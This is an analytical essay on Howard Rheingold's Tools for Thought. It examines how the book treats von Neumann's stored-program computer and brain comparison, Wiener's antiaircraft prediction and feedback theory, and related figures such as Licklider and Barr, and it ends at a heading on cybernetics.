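# Howard Rheingold on von Neumann, Wiener and Shannon in Tools for Thought

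## The book's argument and the place of the three men in it

*Tools for Thought* (1985) is a popular history of the computer by the American writer Howard Rheingold. It follows one idea, that computers can help people think, from Victorian England to the personal computers of the early 1980s. Chapters four to six of the fourteen centre on John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon, whose best-known work on computers, control and communication dates from the 1940s.

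Rheingold is a writer and teacher, not a computer scientist. His own website describes him as a longtime lecturer at Stanford and Berkeley and a pioneer of virtual communities. According to a profile in Edge's *Digerati* (1996), a collection by John Brockman, he wrote *Tools for Thought* in 1984. Simon & Schuster published it in 1985 with the subtitle "The People and Ideas of the Next Computer Revolution". When it went out of print, the rights returned to Rheingold, who put the text online. MIT Press published a new edition in April 2000, with the subtitle "The History and Future of Mind-Expanding Technology" and a chapter drawing on 1999 interviews with Doug Engelbart, Bob Taylor, Alan Kay, Brenda Laurel and Avron Barr. All five come from the part of the story after von Neumann, Wiener and Shannon.

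In a note to the online text, Rheingold calls the book "retrospective futurism" because he was trying, in the early 1980s, to picture the mid-1990s. He had discovered Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that developed the Alto, an early personal computer. He had also discovered Engelbart, an engineer who had spent some thirty years on a system for "augmenting" human intellect. Journalists were writing about teenagers who founded companies in garages, and he thought they were overlooking the origins of the idea of personal computing. So he went back to George Boole, Charles Babbage, Alan Turing and "especially von Neumann". The order in which he worked affects how far one can trust his account, because starting with people who were building interactive computers and then looking for their predecessors gave him a reason to attribute to the older men a purpose that some of them may not have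 had.

Rheingold (2000), in *Tools for Thought*, sorts his characters into three groups. The "patriarchs", who laid the foundations in mathematics, logic and early machinery, include Babbage, Ada Lovelace, Boole, Turing, von Neumann, Wiener and Shannon. The "pioneers" (J.C.R. Licklider, Engelbart, Taylor and Kay) turned the calculating machine into something a person could work with directly. The "infonauts" (Barr, Laurel and Ted Nelson) were the younger people of the 1980s who were exploring what to do with it. The grouping is loose. Rheingold says that many of the patriarchs died decades or centuries ago, but Shannon was still alive.

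Rheingold gives a short portrait of each man in chapter one. Von Neumann is the central figure in the group that devised the stored program. Wiener connects computers with living organisms through cybernetics and later refuses to do research that could lead to weapons. Shannon applies Boole's algebra to switching circuits and then founds information theory. Rheingold also credits von Neumann with inventing the first electronic digital computer, which is wrong. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly were already building ENIAC, the wartime calculator at the University of Pennsylvania, when von Neumann joined the project.

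According to Rheingold, the patriarchs shared the goal of building "a mental lever", a tool to increase the power of their own minds. He gives reasons to doubt this in the same chapter, where he grants that their reasons for wanting computing devices varied as much as their personalities, and that many of the earliest theorists had no idea their work would end up in a machine. The shared goal is his interpretation, and it fits some of the men better than others.

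### The universal machine and the mind amplifier

Rheingold's argument in chapter one starts from the universal machine, which Turing described in 1936. Turing imagined a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. He then showed that one such device can do the work of any other if its tape contains the other's table in coded form. Rheingold shortens this to a machine that can simulate "any other machine", though Turing's result covers only machines that follow such step-by-step rules. Because a program determines which particular machine a general-purpose machine imitates, Rheingold concludes that the future of the computer depends on the tasks people can think of for it. The limits, he writes, are "not in the hardware but in our minds".

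A machine with no fixed task can be used as a mind amplifier, which extends a person's thinking, or as a replacement for the person. The difference is who chooses the problem and who judges the answer. As long as a person does both, the machine is an amplifier, however much work it does in between. Rheingold's amplifiers do a good deal of the thinking, since he writes that the patriarchs wanted machines to take over the "more mechanical aspects of thought".

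Rheingold says that no machine will replace the human mind "at least not in the foreseeable future", though he does not rule out intelligent machines. In the near term, he says, that question matters less than learning to handle a device that can become whatever people clearly imagine. He places more hope in people thinking together through computers, and he compares the likely effect with that of printing, which changed Europe because of what books allowed people to know.

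### Licklider and the interim

Chapter seven presents the theory behind the amplifier through Licklider, who came to computers from cybernetics. He was a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studied hearing. Rheingold (1985) writes that after the war, the movement that Wiener and others inspired led Licklider to build models of the nervous system. His model of how the brain perceives pitch became too complicated to work out by hand or on the analog computers of the day, so in 1957 he began to record how he spent his working hours.

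Licklider (1960) reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them, but saw the relation as soon as he had a graph. In one case he needed several hours of calculation to put six experiments on speech and noise into comparable form, and then a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He admitted that one man observing himself was a poor sample. He was more troubled that he often chose problems for clerical convenience rather than intellectual interest.

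Licklider's remedy was a partnership he called symbiosis, the biological term for two unlike organisms living in close union, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. The machine could also suggest courses of action and recognise patterns, but in those areas it would have "a clearly secondary status". This is the most exact statement the book draws on of the idea of the computer as an amplifier. But Licklider distinguished symbiosis from what an earlier writer had called "mechanically extended man", in which the machine only extends the arm or the eye. He wanted a partner that could reveal flaws in his reasoning while he was still working out the question.

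Rheingold contrasts Licklider with the young founders of artificial intelligence (AI), who met at Dartmouth in 1956 and who, he writes, were more interested in replacing the scientist than "the scientist's file clerk". He is right about what each side was building, but Licklider's paper is much friendlier to AI than the contrast suggests. Licklider wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm". He pointed to a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also wrote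 that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", which left open whether they always would. He counted himself among the enthusiasts for AI and disagreed with the others about timing and what to build first.

In October 1962 Licklider took charge of a new computing office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency and began by funding thirteen research groups. One result was Project MAC at MIT, where AI researchers and the designers of interactive systems worked together for some years before separating. By this point in the book, von Neumann, Wiener and Shannon are mostly background. Wiener appears as an inspiration, von Neumann as an earlier example of a scientist at the centre of a military programme, and Shannon as the mentor of Ivan Sutherland, whose Sketchpad program let a user draw directly on a screen.

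Chapter seven dates Licklider's book *Libraries of the Future* to 1959 and presents it as a step towards symbiosis, but the book came out in 1965, after his paper on symbiosis. The chapter also says the human-computer partnership will think as no "human being" has ever thought, but Licklider wrote "human brain".

### Barr's expert systems as a bridge

Rheingold opens chapter thirteen by asking whether computers will be tools for extending the mind or "a new kind of intelligent species". He looks for an answer in the work of Avron Barr, a Stanford researcher on expert systems. These programs combined a store of facts about one narrow subject, if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists, and a means of showing the user how the program had reached its advice. The first was DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN,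 from the mid-1970s, used doctors' answers to questions about a patient's infection to recommend treatment.

Rheingold returns to Shannon to explain why such programs need rules of thumb. A chess program could in principle examine every line of play, but Shannon had noted in 1950 that the possibilities multiply too fast. With only two choices at each move, there are eight positions after three moves and more than 18 quintillion after sixty-four. A useful program has to discard nearly all of them unexamined, as a strong human player does. This passage is hard to reconcile with chapter one's claim that the limits of computing are not in the hardware. So is the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov, which came in large part from very fast search on purpose-built chips.

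Expert systems look like a bridge because they come out of AI research but exist for people to consult. Barr and his colleagues called their aim "transfer of expertise". A program had to solve the problem, explain its reasoning and teach the knowledge it held. A specialist who disagreed with the advice could ask for the chain of rules behind it and correct the faulty rule. Barr hoped that the same method would show two experts exactly where they disagreed, and he dreamed of using it in diplomacy and arms control.

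The evidence in the chapter supports the bridge less well than Rheingold supposes. In the one trial he describes, MYCIN and eight physicians received the same ten case histories of meningitis, and eight outside specialists rated the unlabelled recommendations, ranking MYCIN first. Because the trial compared the program with doctors, its result is an argument for replacing them. To show that the program amplifies doctors' abilities, one would have to compare doctors who use it with doctors who do not. Rheingold says that doctors diagnosed more accurately with MYCIN's help, but he gives no figures, and the book's notes cite no study.

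Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and critic of AI, raised a different objection. He thought it absurd to suppose that one could capture the essence of a wise teacher by observing her. Barr replied that AI did not exist yet, and he shared Weizenbaum's worry about the ethical decisions it would bring. But his favourite comparison does not fit the idea of AI as a tool. Engineers learned to fly when they stopped copying birds, and he suggested that machine intelligence might likewise come to differ from human intelligence as a jet differs from an eagle. Rheingold partly agrees. He closes the chapter by allowing that AI might bypass the technologies that merely augment people, and he recalls Licklider's view of symbiosis as a step towards AI lasting decades or centuries.

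Expert systems did not develop as Barr expected. The market for them shrank at the end of the 1980s, and later AI relied mainly on learning from data rather than on rules drawn from interviews. In his 2021 review of *Tools for Thought*, Jorge Arango calls the choice of infonauts "more questionable" than that of the two older groups, but he excuses Rheingold because prediction is hard. He also makes a complaint that bears on the book's main argument: he finished it knowing the history of mind-amplifying computers but with no deeper understanding of how they augment thinking.

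In the last chapter, Rheingold leaves the opening question of chapter thirteen to the public. He writes that people must decide whether computers will be "our masters, our servants, or our partners", and that experts alone should not make the decision. He asks what the patriarchs would have made of the infonauts but does not answer. He mentions von Neumann as one of the makers of the technology and uses the phrase "von Neumann-type computer" for what Intel put on a chip in 1971. He does not name Wiener in either of the last two chapters, although chapter fourteen includes several paragraphs on Weizenbaum's warning against handing human decisions to machines, a subject Wiener had written about at length.

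Rheingold has continued to use the language of amplification since. In a 2022 interview for Arango's podcast, The Informed Life, he said that the web had changed the course of mind-augmenting technology. On 24 December 2024 he shared a piece with an online group under the title *AI for IA*. IA usually stands for intelligence augmentation, so the title presents AI as a means to that older goal. Markoff (2024) still contrasts the two in *Two computer scientists, two visions*, which describes computing as having split sixty years earlier between expanding the human mind and replacing it.

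### What the three chapters rest on

Rheingold interviewed many of his pioneers and infonauts but relied on books for the patriarchs. Of the 37 notes to chapters four to six, 16 cite five secondary works: Steve Heims's double biography of von Neumann and Wiener, Herman Goldstine's history of the computer, Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, Andrew Hodges's life of Turing, and Jeremy Campbell's *Grammatical Man*, a popular book on information. Only nine notes cite anything that von Neumann, Wiener or Shannon wrote.

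| Chapter | Notes | The five secondary works | The subject's own writings | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four (von Neumann) | 17 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Five (Wiener) | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Six (Shannon) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The count is a rough guide, since an author can read more than he cites. Still, the chapter on von Neumann, the patriarch who mattered most to Rheingold, cites the least of its subject's own writing. Its only primary source is a report that von Neumann wrote with Goldstine and Arthur Burks, and no note mentions *The Computer and the Brain*, his last work comparing the two. Six of the seventeen notes cite Goldstine, who worked with von Neumann and sided with him in the quarrel with Eckert and Mauchly over who had invented what.

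## The stored program and the comparison with the brain: von Neumann

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born mathematician who had worked on logic, quantum physics and game theory before he came to computers. During the war he took charge of the mathematical calculations at Los Alamos, where the United States was building the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1944 he met Herman Goldstine, an Army mathematician, at the railway station in Aberdeen, Maryland, and Goldstine told him about ENIAC. Much of chapter four of *Tools for Thought*, "Johnny Builds Bombs and Johnny Builds Brains", is about what followed from that meeting.

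### From rewiring to a stored program

The Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables, which gunners used to aim. A skilled person took twenty hours to calculate one trajectory, while ENIAC took less than thirty seconds. But setting up the machine for a new problem could take days (Rheingold, 1985).

The delay arose because ENIAC had no list of instructions to change. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (2014), compare it to a platoon of electronic adding machines marching to a common beat. Twenty of its units, the accumulators, each held a number and could add to it. For every new problem, the operators ran cables between the units and set their switches. When a unit finished, it sent a pulse down a cable to start the next one, whose switches determined what it did. The cables and switches were the program, and their number limited its size. The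 multiplier, for instance, had 24 sets of controls, so no program could contain more than 24 multiplication orders. One member of the ENIAC team later likened the work to designing a special-purpose computer out of ENIAC's parts for each application.

The wiring did make ENIAC fast. The Harvard Mark I, an earlier calculator, read its orders one at a time from paper tape and could go no faster than the tape. To get both speed and flexibility, the designers needed to keep the orders in a memory as fast as the rest of the machine, but ENIAC's electronic memory was far too small. It held 200 decimal digits and used about 11,000 of the machine's nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014), quote a 1946 lecture in which J. Presper Eckert estimated that the cables, switches and tables held the equivalent of about 7,000 more digits.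 Eckert had since invented a cheaper memory, the mercury delay line, which stored digits as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury. With enough of it, he said, the program could go into the memory as well, and the next machine, EDVAC, would have no cords or plugs and few switches.

Rheingold explains the new arrangement by comparing memory to a row of numbered "cubbyholes". Suppose box 1 holds 7, box 2 holds 5, and box 3 holds the order to add the contents of boxes 1 and 2 and put the result in box 4. When the machine carries out the order, it puts 12 in box 4. If box 1 held 9 instead, the same order would give 14, because it refers to boxes and not to specific numbers.

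The order in box 3 is also a number. In a made-up code where a first digit of 1 means "add" and the next three digits are box numbers, it is 1124. Adding 120 turns it into 1244, the order to add boxes 2 and 4 and put the result in box 4. If box 2 holds 5 and box 4 holds 12, the result is 17. The machine can make that change itself, with the circuit it uses for any other sum. To add up a column of a thousand numbers, a programmer can write one adding order and have the machine raise the box number in it by one on each pass.

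Rheingold goes further and writes that a program could now "even modify other programs". Von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), which set out the design, allowed much less. The first digit of each word in memory marked it as an order or a number, and Haigh and colleagues point out that when a program wrote to an order, only the address in it changed. Later designs, including von Neumann's own at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, dropped the restriction.

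Rheingold presents the stored program as one "simple change", but it combined at least two: writing the instructions as coded numbers and keeping them in the same memory as the data. ENIAC adopted only the first, in the spring of 1948, and that was enough to end the recabling for each new problem. A team wired the machine once to decode numbered orders, which programmers then set on banks of switches. A running program could read these orders but not alter them. A shared, writable memory let a machine load a program at electronic speed and change the addresses in its instructions, and designers no longer had to guess how much room to give instructions and data.

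The von Neumann architecture divides such a machine into a few units. A processing unit does the arithmetic and logic. A control unit fetches the orders, normally in sequence, and has the other units carry them out. One memory holds both orders and data, and input and output devices connect the machine with its users. Rheingold takes this list from the report that von Neumann wrote with Goldstine and Arthur Burks in 1946, but the *First Draft* already made this division. As he rightly says, the architecture's main drawback is that the machine does one thing at a time, so a long program takes a long time.

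### Who invented it, and which machine came first

The *First Draft* bore only von Neumann's name, though Rheingold writes that it "reflected the conclusions of the group". He reports Goldstine's defence, that it was a working paper never meant for publication, and the less charitable view of Eckert and John Mauchly. According to History of Information, an online reference work, von Neumann circulated the paper to 24 people connected with the project on 30 June 1945. Army lawyers later treated this circulation as publication, which barred a patent on the ideas in the paper.

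Goldstine credited von Neumann with the report as a whole, its circuit notation, its instruction set, with a worked-out sorting program, and the principle of executing one instruction at a time. Rheingold warns that Goldstine's perspective was partial. Recent historians still disagree about who contributed what. Haigh and colleagues think the question is partly misframed, since the report contained at least three groups of ideas: a way of writing programs, an arrangement of units, and a choice of hardware. On the evidence, Eckert has the best claim to the memory that made the design practical, and von Neumann to the abstract plan and the instruction code. In chapter four, Rheingold calls this the work of a group with von Neumann as its best spokesman, which is much nearer the truth than the credit he gives von Neumann in chapter one.

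Rheingold is less reliable on Turing, whose 1936 paper he credits with "exactly the same idea" in abstract form. The universal machine does keep its program on the same tape as its data, but it has no numbered boxes, and the computer builders of the 1940s rarely mentioned it. Von Neumann knew the paper and explained the universal machine in lecture notes from the second half of 1945. He presented it as a theory of what machines can compute, and remarked that the analogy with a real computer breaks down because nobody can wait forever for an answer. No document shows that von Neumann took the design of EDVAC from it.

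A separate dispute concerns the origins of ENIAC. Mauchly had spent five days in June 1941 with John Atanasoff, a physicist in Iowa who had built a small electronic calculator, and in 1973 a federal court ruled that ENIAC derived from Atanasoff's work. Rheingold describes the dispute fairly and adds that ENIAC was on a far larger scale than Atanasoff's machine.

Rheingold also states that the first binary, serial machine with a stored program was EDSAC, at Cambridge. But a small machine at Manchester, which its builders called the Baby, ran a stored program almost a year earlier.

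| Machine | First ran a coded program | Where it kept the instructions | Writable memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC after conversion | 12 April 1948 | On switches, read-only | 200 decimal digits |
| Manchester Baby | 21 June 1948 | With the data, on a cathode-ray tube | 32 words of 32 binary digits |
| EDSAC | 6 May 1949 | With the data, in mercury delay lines | 512 words of 17 binary digits |

The Baby was binary and serial, handling the digits of a number one after another, so it meets all three of Rheingold's conditions. But it was built to test a new kind of memory and never solved a useful problem. Historians usually call EDSAC, which ran until 1958, the first practical stored-program computer, and Rheingold should have described it that way.

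### What von Neumann wanted computers for

Rheingold thinks that von Neumann was "most keen" on the computer as an extension of the intellect. He relies mainly on a passage from Steve Heims's biography, in which Heims writes that von Neumann regarded the machine as an extension of its user. A memorandum von Neumann wrote in November 1945 also provides some evidence. In it he proposed that the Princeton computer display its results as graphs on an oscilloscope screen, which would have saved Licklider many of the hours he later spent plotting. But looking at a graph after a calculation falls short of thinking a problem through with a machine, and Rheingold concedes that a personal, interactive computer "was not an interesting enough problem" for von Neumann.

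The problems that interested von Neumann were often military. ENIAC's first job, in December 1945, was a trial calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Its first production work after its 1948 conversion was a simulation of nuclear chain reactions, which his wife Klara helped prepare and run. He later advised the government on long-range missiles and was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, not its director, as Rheingold says.

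Von Neumann also argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Rheingold cites a remark printed in *Life* magazine in February 1957, a few weeks after von Neumann's death, that if someone proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if at five o'clock, why not at one. The wording is second-hand, but Rheingold says that the public record and the biographers agree on von Neumann's views. This is awkward for the book's main idea because a mind amplifier can serve any purpose its user has. Rheingold's central patriarch used his for weapons, while Wiener gave up weapons research.

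### The brain as a network of switches

Von Neumann described EDVAC's circuits in symbols he borrowed from a theory of the brain that Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, had published in 1943. People drew from the theory the argument that nerve cells are on-off switches, that networks of switches can carry out logic, and that a machine built of switches can therefore do what a brain does.

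The first step has a basis in biology, since a nerve cell either sends a pulse along its fibre or does not. But Rheingold notes in chapter five that neurons do not act strictly as "all-or-none" devices. A model that records only "on" or "off" omits the varying strength of the signals a cell receives, the rate and timing of its pulses, and the chemical changes that alter how it responds.

The second step is mathematics, and it is correct. A McCulloch-Pitts neuron counts how many of its inputs are on and fires if the count reaches a fixed threshold. With two inputs, a threshold of 2 gives the logical operation AND, and a threshold of 1 gives OR:

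| Input A | Input B | Inputs on | Threshold 2 (AND) | Threshold 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | silent | silent |
| on | off | 1 | silent | fires |
| off | on | 1 | silent | fires |
| on | on | 2 | fires | fires |

McCulloch and Pitts also allowed inputs that prevent a neuron from firing, so a neuron can compute NOT. AND and NOT together are enough to build any rule that assigns an output to each combination of inputs, as Shannon had already found with electrical switches. With an outside tape to store symbols, these networks can compute whatever a Turing machine can.

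Von Neumann thought the generality of the result was a problem. In a letter to Wiener in November 1946, he argued that if a suitable network exists for any behaviour that one can describe exactly, then knowing this doesn't help us work out which network the brain uses. The theorem is about what switches can do, so it would hold even if the brain contained no switches.

The theorem alone does not establish the third step, which also assumes that someone could describe everything a brain does exactly enough to build a machine that does it, and that the machine would be small and fast enough to be useful. Von Neumann doubted the first assumption. In a 1948 lecture he suggested that a complete description of something like recognising similar shapes might be longer than the wiring of the network that does it. His use of neuron symbols in the *First Draft* does not commit him to the third step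 either. The symbols let him set out the logic without discussing particular hardware, which also helped him avoid security classification, according to History of Information.

His fullest treatment is *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), the text of lectures he was too ill to finish or deliver. He estimated that a neuron takes up to about a hundredth of a second to react and recover, while the tubes and transistors of the time took between a millionth and a ten-millionth, making them 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. The brain's advantages were its number of neurons, which he put at about ten billion (later counts give about 86 billion), and their low energy use, perhaps a hundred-millionth of an artificial switch's or less. He inferred that a brain does many things at once, slowly, whereas a computer does a few things very quickly, one after another.

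The difference in precision was more revealing. Nerves seem to convey quantities by the rate of their pulses, and counting a hundred or so pulses gives a quantity to within about one part in a hundred. Von Neumann concluded that the nervous system works to two or three decimal digits, whereas computers used ten or twelve. Computers needed the extra digits because small errors grow over a long chain of calculations. The brain is too imprecise to get reliable results from such a chain, so it must use some other method, with fewer steps in succession. He ended by saying that the brain's language, whatever it is, must differ considerably from what people call mathematics.

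Rheingold credits von Neumann with being among the first to suggest "analogies and differences" between computers and brains, but the chapter explains only the analogies. Without von Neumann's figures on the differences, a reader can easily take the chapter's title literally and suppose that he thought he was building a brain. Von Neumann did the most to connect the two subjects, but he had also calculated how unlike computers and brains were. His reasons would have strengthened Rheingold's case for the computer as a partner whose abilities differ from its user's.

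Rheingold writes that nerve-net theory met "a less than glorious fate" once neurophysiology had advanced beyond the 1940s. This is fair as a statement about biology, but engineers later revived the idea. In 1986, a year after the book appeared, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an efficient way to train networks of many layers, which now underlie the leading AI systems, including large language models. The units in these networks descend from the McCulloch-Pitts neuron, but each input has a weight that training adjusts, and the output usually varies by degrees instead of jumping from off to on. The training method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, which it could not do if every unit were a plain switch.

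The success of these networks therefore does not show that the 1943 model of the brain was right. Engineers got their results partly by giving up its all-or-none rule, and they judge a network by how well it performs, whether or not nerve cells work the same way. The usual training method also passes corrections backwards through the network, and neuroscientists have not established that brains do anything equivalent. Modern AI does lend some support to the third step of the old argument, since machines built of switches now do many things that once only brains could do, although they do them without copying the brain.

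### Viruses and self-reproducing automata

Von Neumann's second objection to studying the brain was that the available tools were too crude. In Rheingold's version, brain researchers were like people who try to understand computers by bashing them together and examining the wreckage. In the 1946 letter, von Neumann included himself in the criticism, saying that he, Wiener and Pitts had chosen to begin with "the most complicated object under the sun". He proposed starting with bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, because they reproduce but are vastly simpler than a brain.

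Rheingold judges that von Neumann "turned out to be right", and the history of biology supports that judgment. An experiment with bacteriophages in 1952 gave strong evidence that genes consist of DNA, James Watson and Francis Crick published its structure the next year, and by the late 1960s biologists had worked out the genetic code. Nobody has decoded the brain to a comparable degree. A bacteriophage relies on the machinery of the bacterium it infects, so it does not really reproduce by itself, as Rheingold suggests it does. This matters for what von Neumann did next, because a machine that copies itself has to contain its own copying machinery.

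In 1948 von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to reproduce itself. Rheingold lists raw materials, a program of instructions, an automaton that follows them, a means of duplicating them and a supervisory unit. The supervisor has the automaton build a new machine according to the instructions, then has the copier duplicate the instructions and puts the duplicate into the new machine. A complete blueprint of the machine would seem to need to contain a blueprint of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the instructions twice. The automaton carries them out, and the separate copier duplicates them without interpreting them.

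Living cells use DNA in the same two ways that von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its instructions. They read genes to make proteins, and before they divide they copy the whole sequence, whatever it codes for. Rheingold calls von Neumann's scheme "an excellent description of the DNA direction of protein synthesis", but protein synthesis corresponds only to the building of the new machine, not to the copying of its instructions. Von Neumann also saw that an accidental change in the instructions would pass to the offspring, as a mutation does. He worked all this out by logic five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and biologists made their discoveries independently of him.

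To prove that self-reproduction was possible in principle, von Neumann moved from machine parts to a grid of squares, an idea from his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. According to the account that Rheingold quotes, a pattern of about 200,000 squares can reproduce itself. The pattern is that large because von Neumann also wanted it to be able to do any computation. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton published a pattern of 86 squares with eight states that copies itself but can do little else. Rheingold ends the chapter by saying that von Neumann died before he could "achieve a breakthrough" in this field, which seems inconsistent with the proof Rheingold has just described. Von Neumann left the manuscript unfinished, and Burks completed and published it in 1966.

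The chapter's most striking picture is Rheingold's extension of an idea von Neumann had in 1950, a factory containing the machinery and blueprints to make identical factories from raw materials. Rheingold adds equipment that finds the materials, and then spaceships that carry the factories to other planets, until they spread through the galaxies like "an anti-entropic swarm of logical locusts". Von Neumann's logic allows this, but only given a supply of suitable parts and energy, and providing these would be most of the engineering problem. Like living things, the factories would create order locally but give off more disorder as waste heat, so "anti-entropic" is wrong to imply that they would reverse the universe's general drift towards disorder. Rheingold wonders in a parenthesis whether the swarm would be mindless. It would certainly have no user, so it has little to do with the mind amplifiers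 his book is about.

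## Feedback, purpose and the dangers of automation: Wiener

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was the son of a Harvard professor who had publicly set out to turn him into a genius. He finished college at fourteen, earned his doctorate at eighteen and spent most of his career teaching mathematics at MIT. Chapter five of *Tools for Thought*, "Ex-Prodigies and Antiaircraft Guns", follows his work from the wartime problem of aiming guns to a general theory of control in machines and living things.

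### Predicting where an aircraft will be

Rheingold asks how anyone can shoot at a plane "that is going as fast as your bullets". Antiaircraft shells in fact flew several times faster than bombers, but they had a long way to climb. A bomber flying at 120 metres a second would move 1.2 kilometres in the ten seconds a shell might take to reach it. Gunners had to aim at where the plane would be, and they could not correct the shell's course after firing.

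Radar gave them the plane's recent positions, but with errors. If each reading can be off by 10 metres in either direction, a speed calculated from two readings one second apart can be off by 20 metres a second, and a prediction for ten seconds ahead can be off by more than 200 metres. Using readings ten seconds apart reduces the speed error to 2 metres a second, but if the pilot has turned in the meantime, the prediction is based on a course he is no longer flying. Wiener treated the plane's path as a message and the radar errors as noise. He used the statistics of both to calculate how much weight to give each past reading to minimise the average squared error of the prediction.

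The method helps only if pilots under fire fly regularly enough for their past movements to indicate their next ones. Najafi and Galison (2003) similarly argue in *The Ontology of the Enemy* that the project's success depended partly on the kind of enemy Wiener imagined in the cockpit. They also report that Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, in September 1940 to volunteer, whereas Rheingold says Bush assigned him to the work.

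Rheingold does not say whether the predictor worked. An official foreword to two papers by Wiener, dated December 1942 and January 1943, states that these applications of his method "did not turn out to be of practical importance". The historian David Mindell judges the design far too complicated to have been useful during the war, and notes that the government ended the project in favour of simpler methods that worked as well. According to The New York Review of Books, the Army chose a less sophisticated system from Bell Laboratories because it would be ready sooner, and the machine Wiener designed with the engineer Julian Bigelow was never used in combat. Engineers still use Wiener's mathematics to separate signals from noise.

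Rheingold describes how D. B. Parkinson, a young Bell engineer, dreamed in the spring of 1940 that a device from his telephone work was aiming a gun. He writes that Bush turned to Wiener when Bell's engineers ran into mathematical difficulties, but the Bell system that the Army adopted did not use Wiener's statistical method. Rheingold also traces "the technological turning point of the Battle of Britain" to Parkinson's dream, although that battle was over by the end of 1940, before Bell had a working system. The system's best-known use was in 1944, against German flying bombs.

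### Correcting an error, and correcting it too much

Wiener became famous for the idea of feedback, the return of information about a system's output to its input so that the system can correct its next action. Rheingold introduces it with a hand reaching for a pencil. The eye sees how far the hand still has to go, and the muscles act to reduce the distance. Similarly, a motor that turns a gun compares the gun's actual angle with the angle ordered and moves to close the gap. Rheingold tends to conflate feedback with prediction, which is the separate task of deciding where the gun should point.

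A feedback loop can fail even when every part of it works. Suppose a hand is 10 centimetres from a pencil and at each step corrects by *k* times the remaining error. The new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. A negative error means the hand has gone past the pencil.

| *k* | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | The hand approaches steadily |
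| 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | It overshoots but settles |
| 2.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | It swings ever more widely |

The hand reaches its target in one step when *k* is 1, but each correction makes the error larger when *k* is above 2.

Wiener and Bigelow knew this fault from machines and wondered whether the body had an equivalent. They asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist then at Harvard Medical School, who told them about the "purpose tremor". A patient with an injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, may have a steady hand at rest. But when he reaches for something, the hand overshoots, overcorrects and swings back and forth, as in the last row of the table. Doctors already knew of the condition, but Wiener and Bigelow had worked out from engineering that something like it should exist. This supports the comparison between hands and guns better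 than a likeness alone would.

Late information has much the same effect as too strong a correction. With *k* equal to 1, the hand should reach the pencil at once. But if it acts on the error from one step earlier, and that error was also 10, the sequence runs 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and repeats without end. The hand keeps passing the pencil because it is responding to its previous position. Wiener later made delay central to his warnings about automatic machines.

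### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published their theory in 1943 as *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends they serve, and many scientists distrusted it because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. (Rheingold's chapter misprints the word as "Technology", which hides the point of the paper.) The three men argued that purpose doesn't require this. They called behaviour purposeful when it is directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation to some other object or event. They called it teleological when feedback from the goal steers it, so that the cause is the present error rather than the future success.

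On this account, as Hong (2004) puts it in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, a person's intentional movement does not differ in essence from that of a torpedo following its target. A thermostat also fits the paper's definition of purpose, because it compares the temperature of a room with its setting and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. The definition concerns only what an object does, although many people will feel that the purpose belongs to whoever set the dial.

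A person looking for something that does not exist is a harder case. Someone who spends years searching for the fountain of youth clearly has a purpose, but cannot stand in any relation to a nonexistent fountain or receive a signal from it. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this difficulty in 1959 with the example of a cat crouching at an empty mouse hole.

The natural reply is that the goal lies inside the system. If a thermostat is set to 30 degrees in a room that its heater can warm only to 25, the heater will run indefinitely. The room never reaches 30 degrees, but the setting exists and explains the heater's behaviour. The searcher likewise has an idea of the fountain and compares each place with it. This reply preserves the link between purpose and feedback but gives up part of the 1943 definition. Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted in 1950 that an observer should be able to recognise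 purpose from the act, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. But an observer cannot tell from outside whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or merely resting. The reply also leaves open what makes an inner state an idea *of* a fountain, which is most of what philosophers want to know about purpose, and the 1943 paper explained how a system can pursue a goal without explaining how it comes to have one.

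### Cybernetics and the Macy meetings

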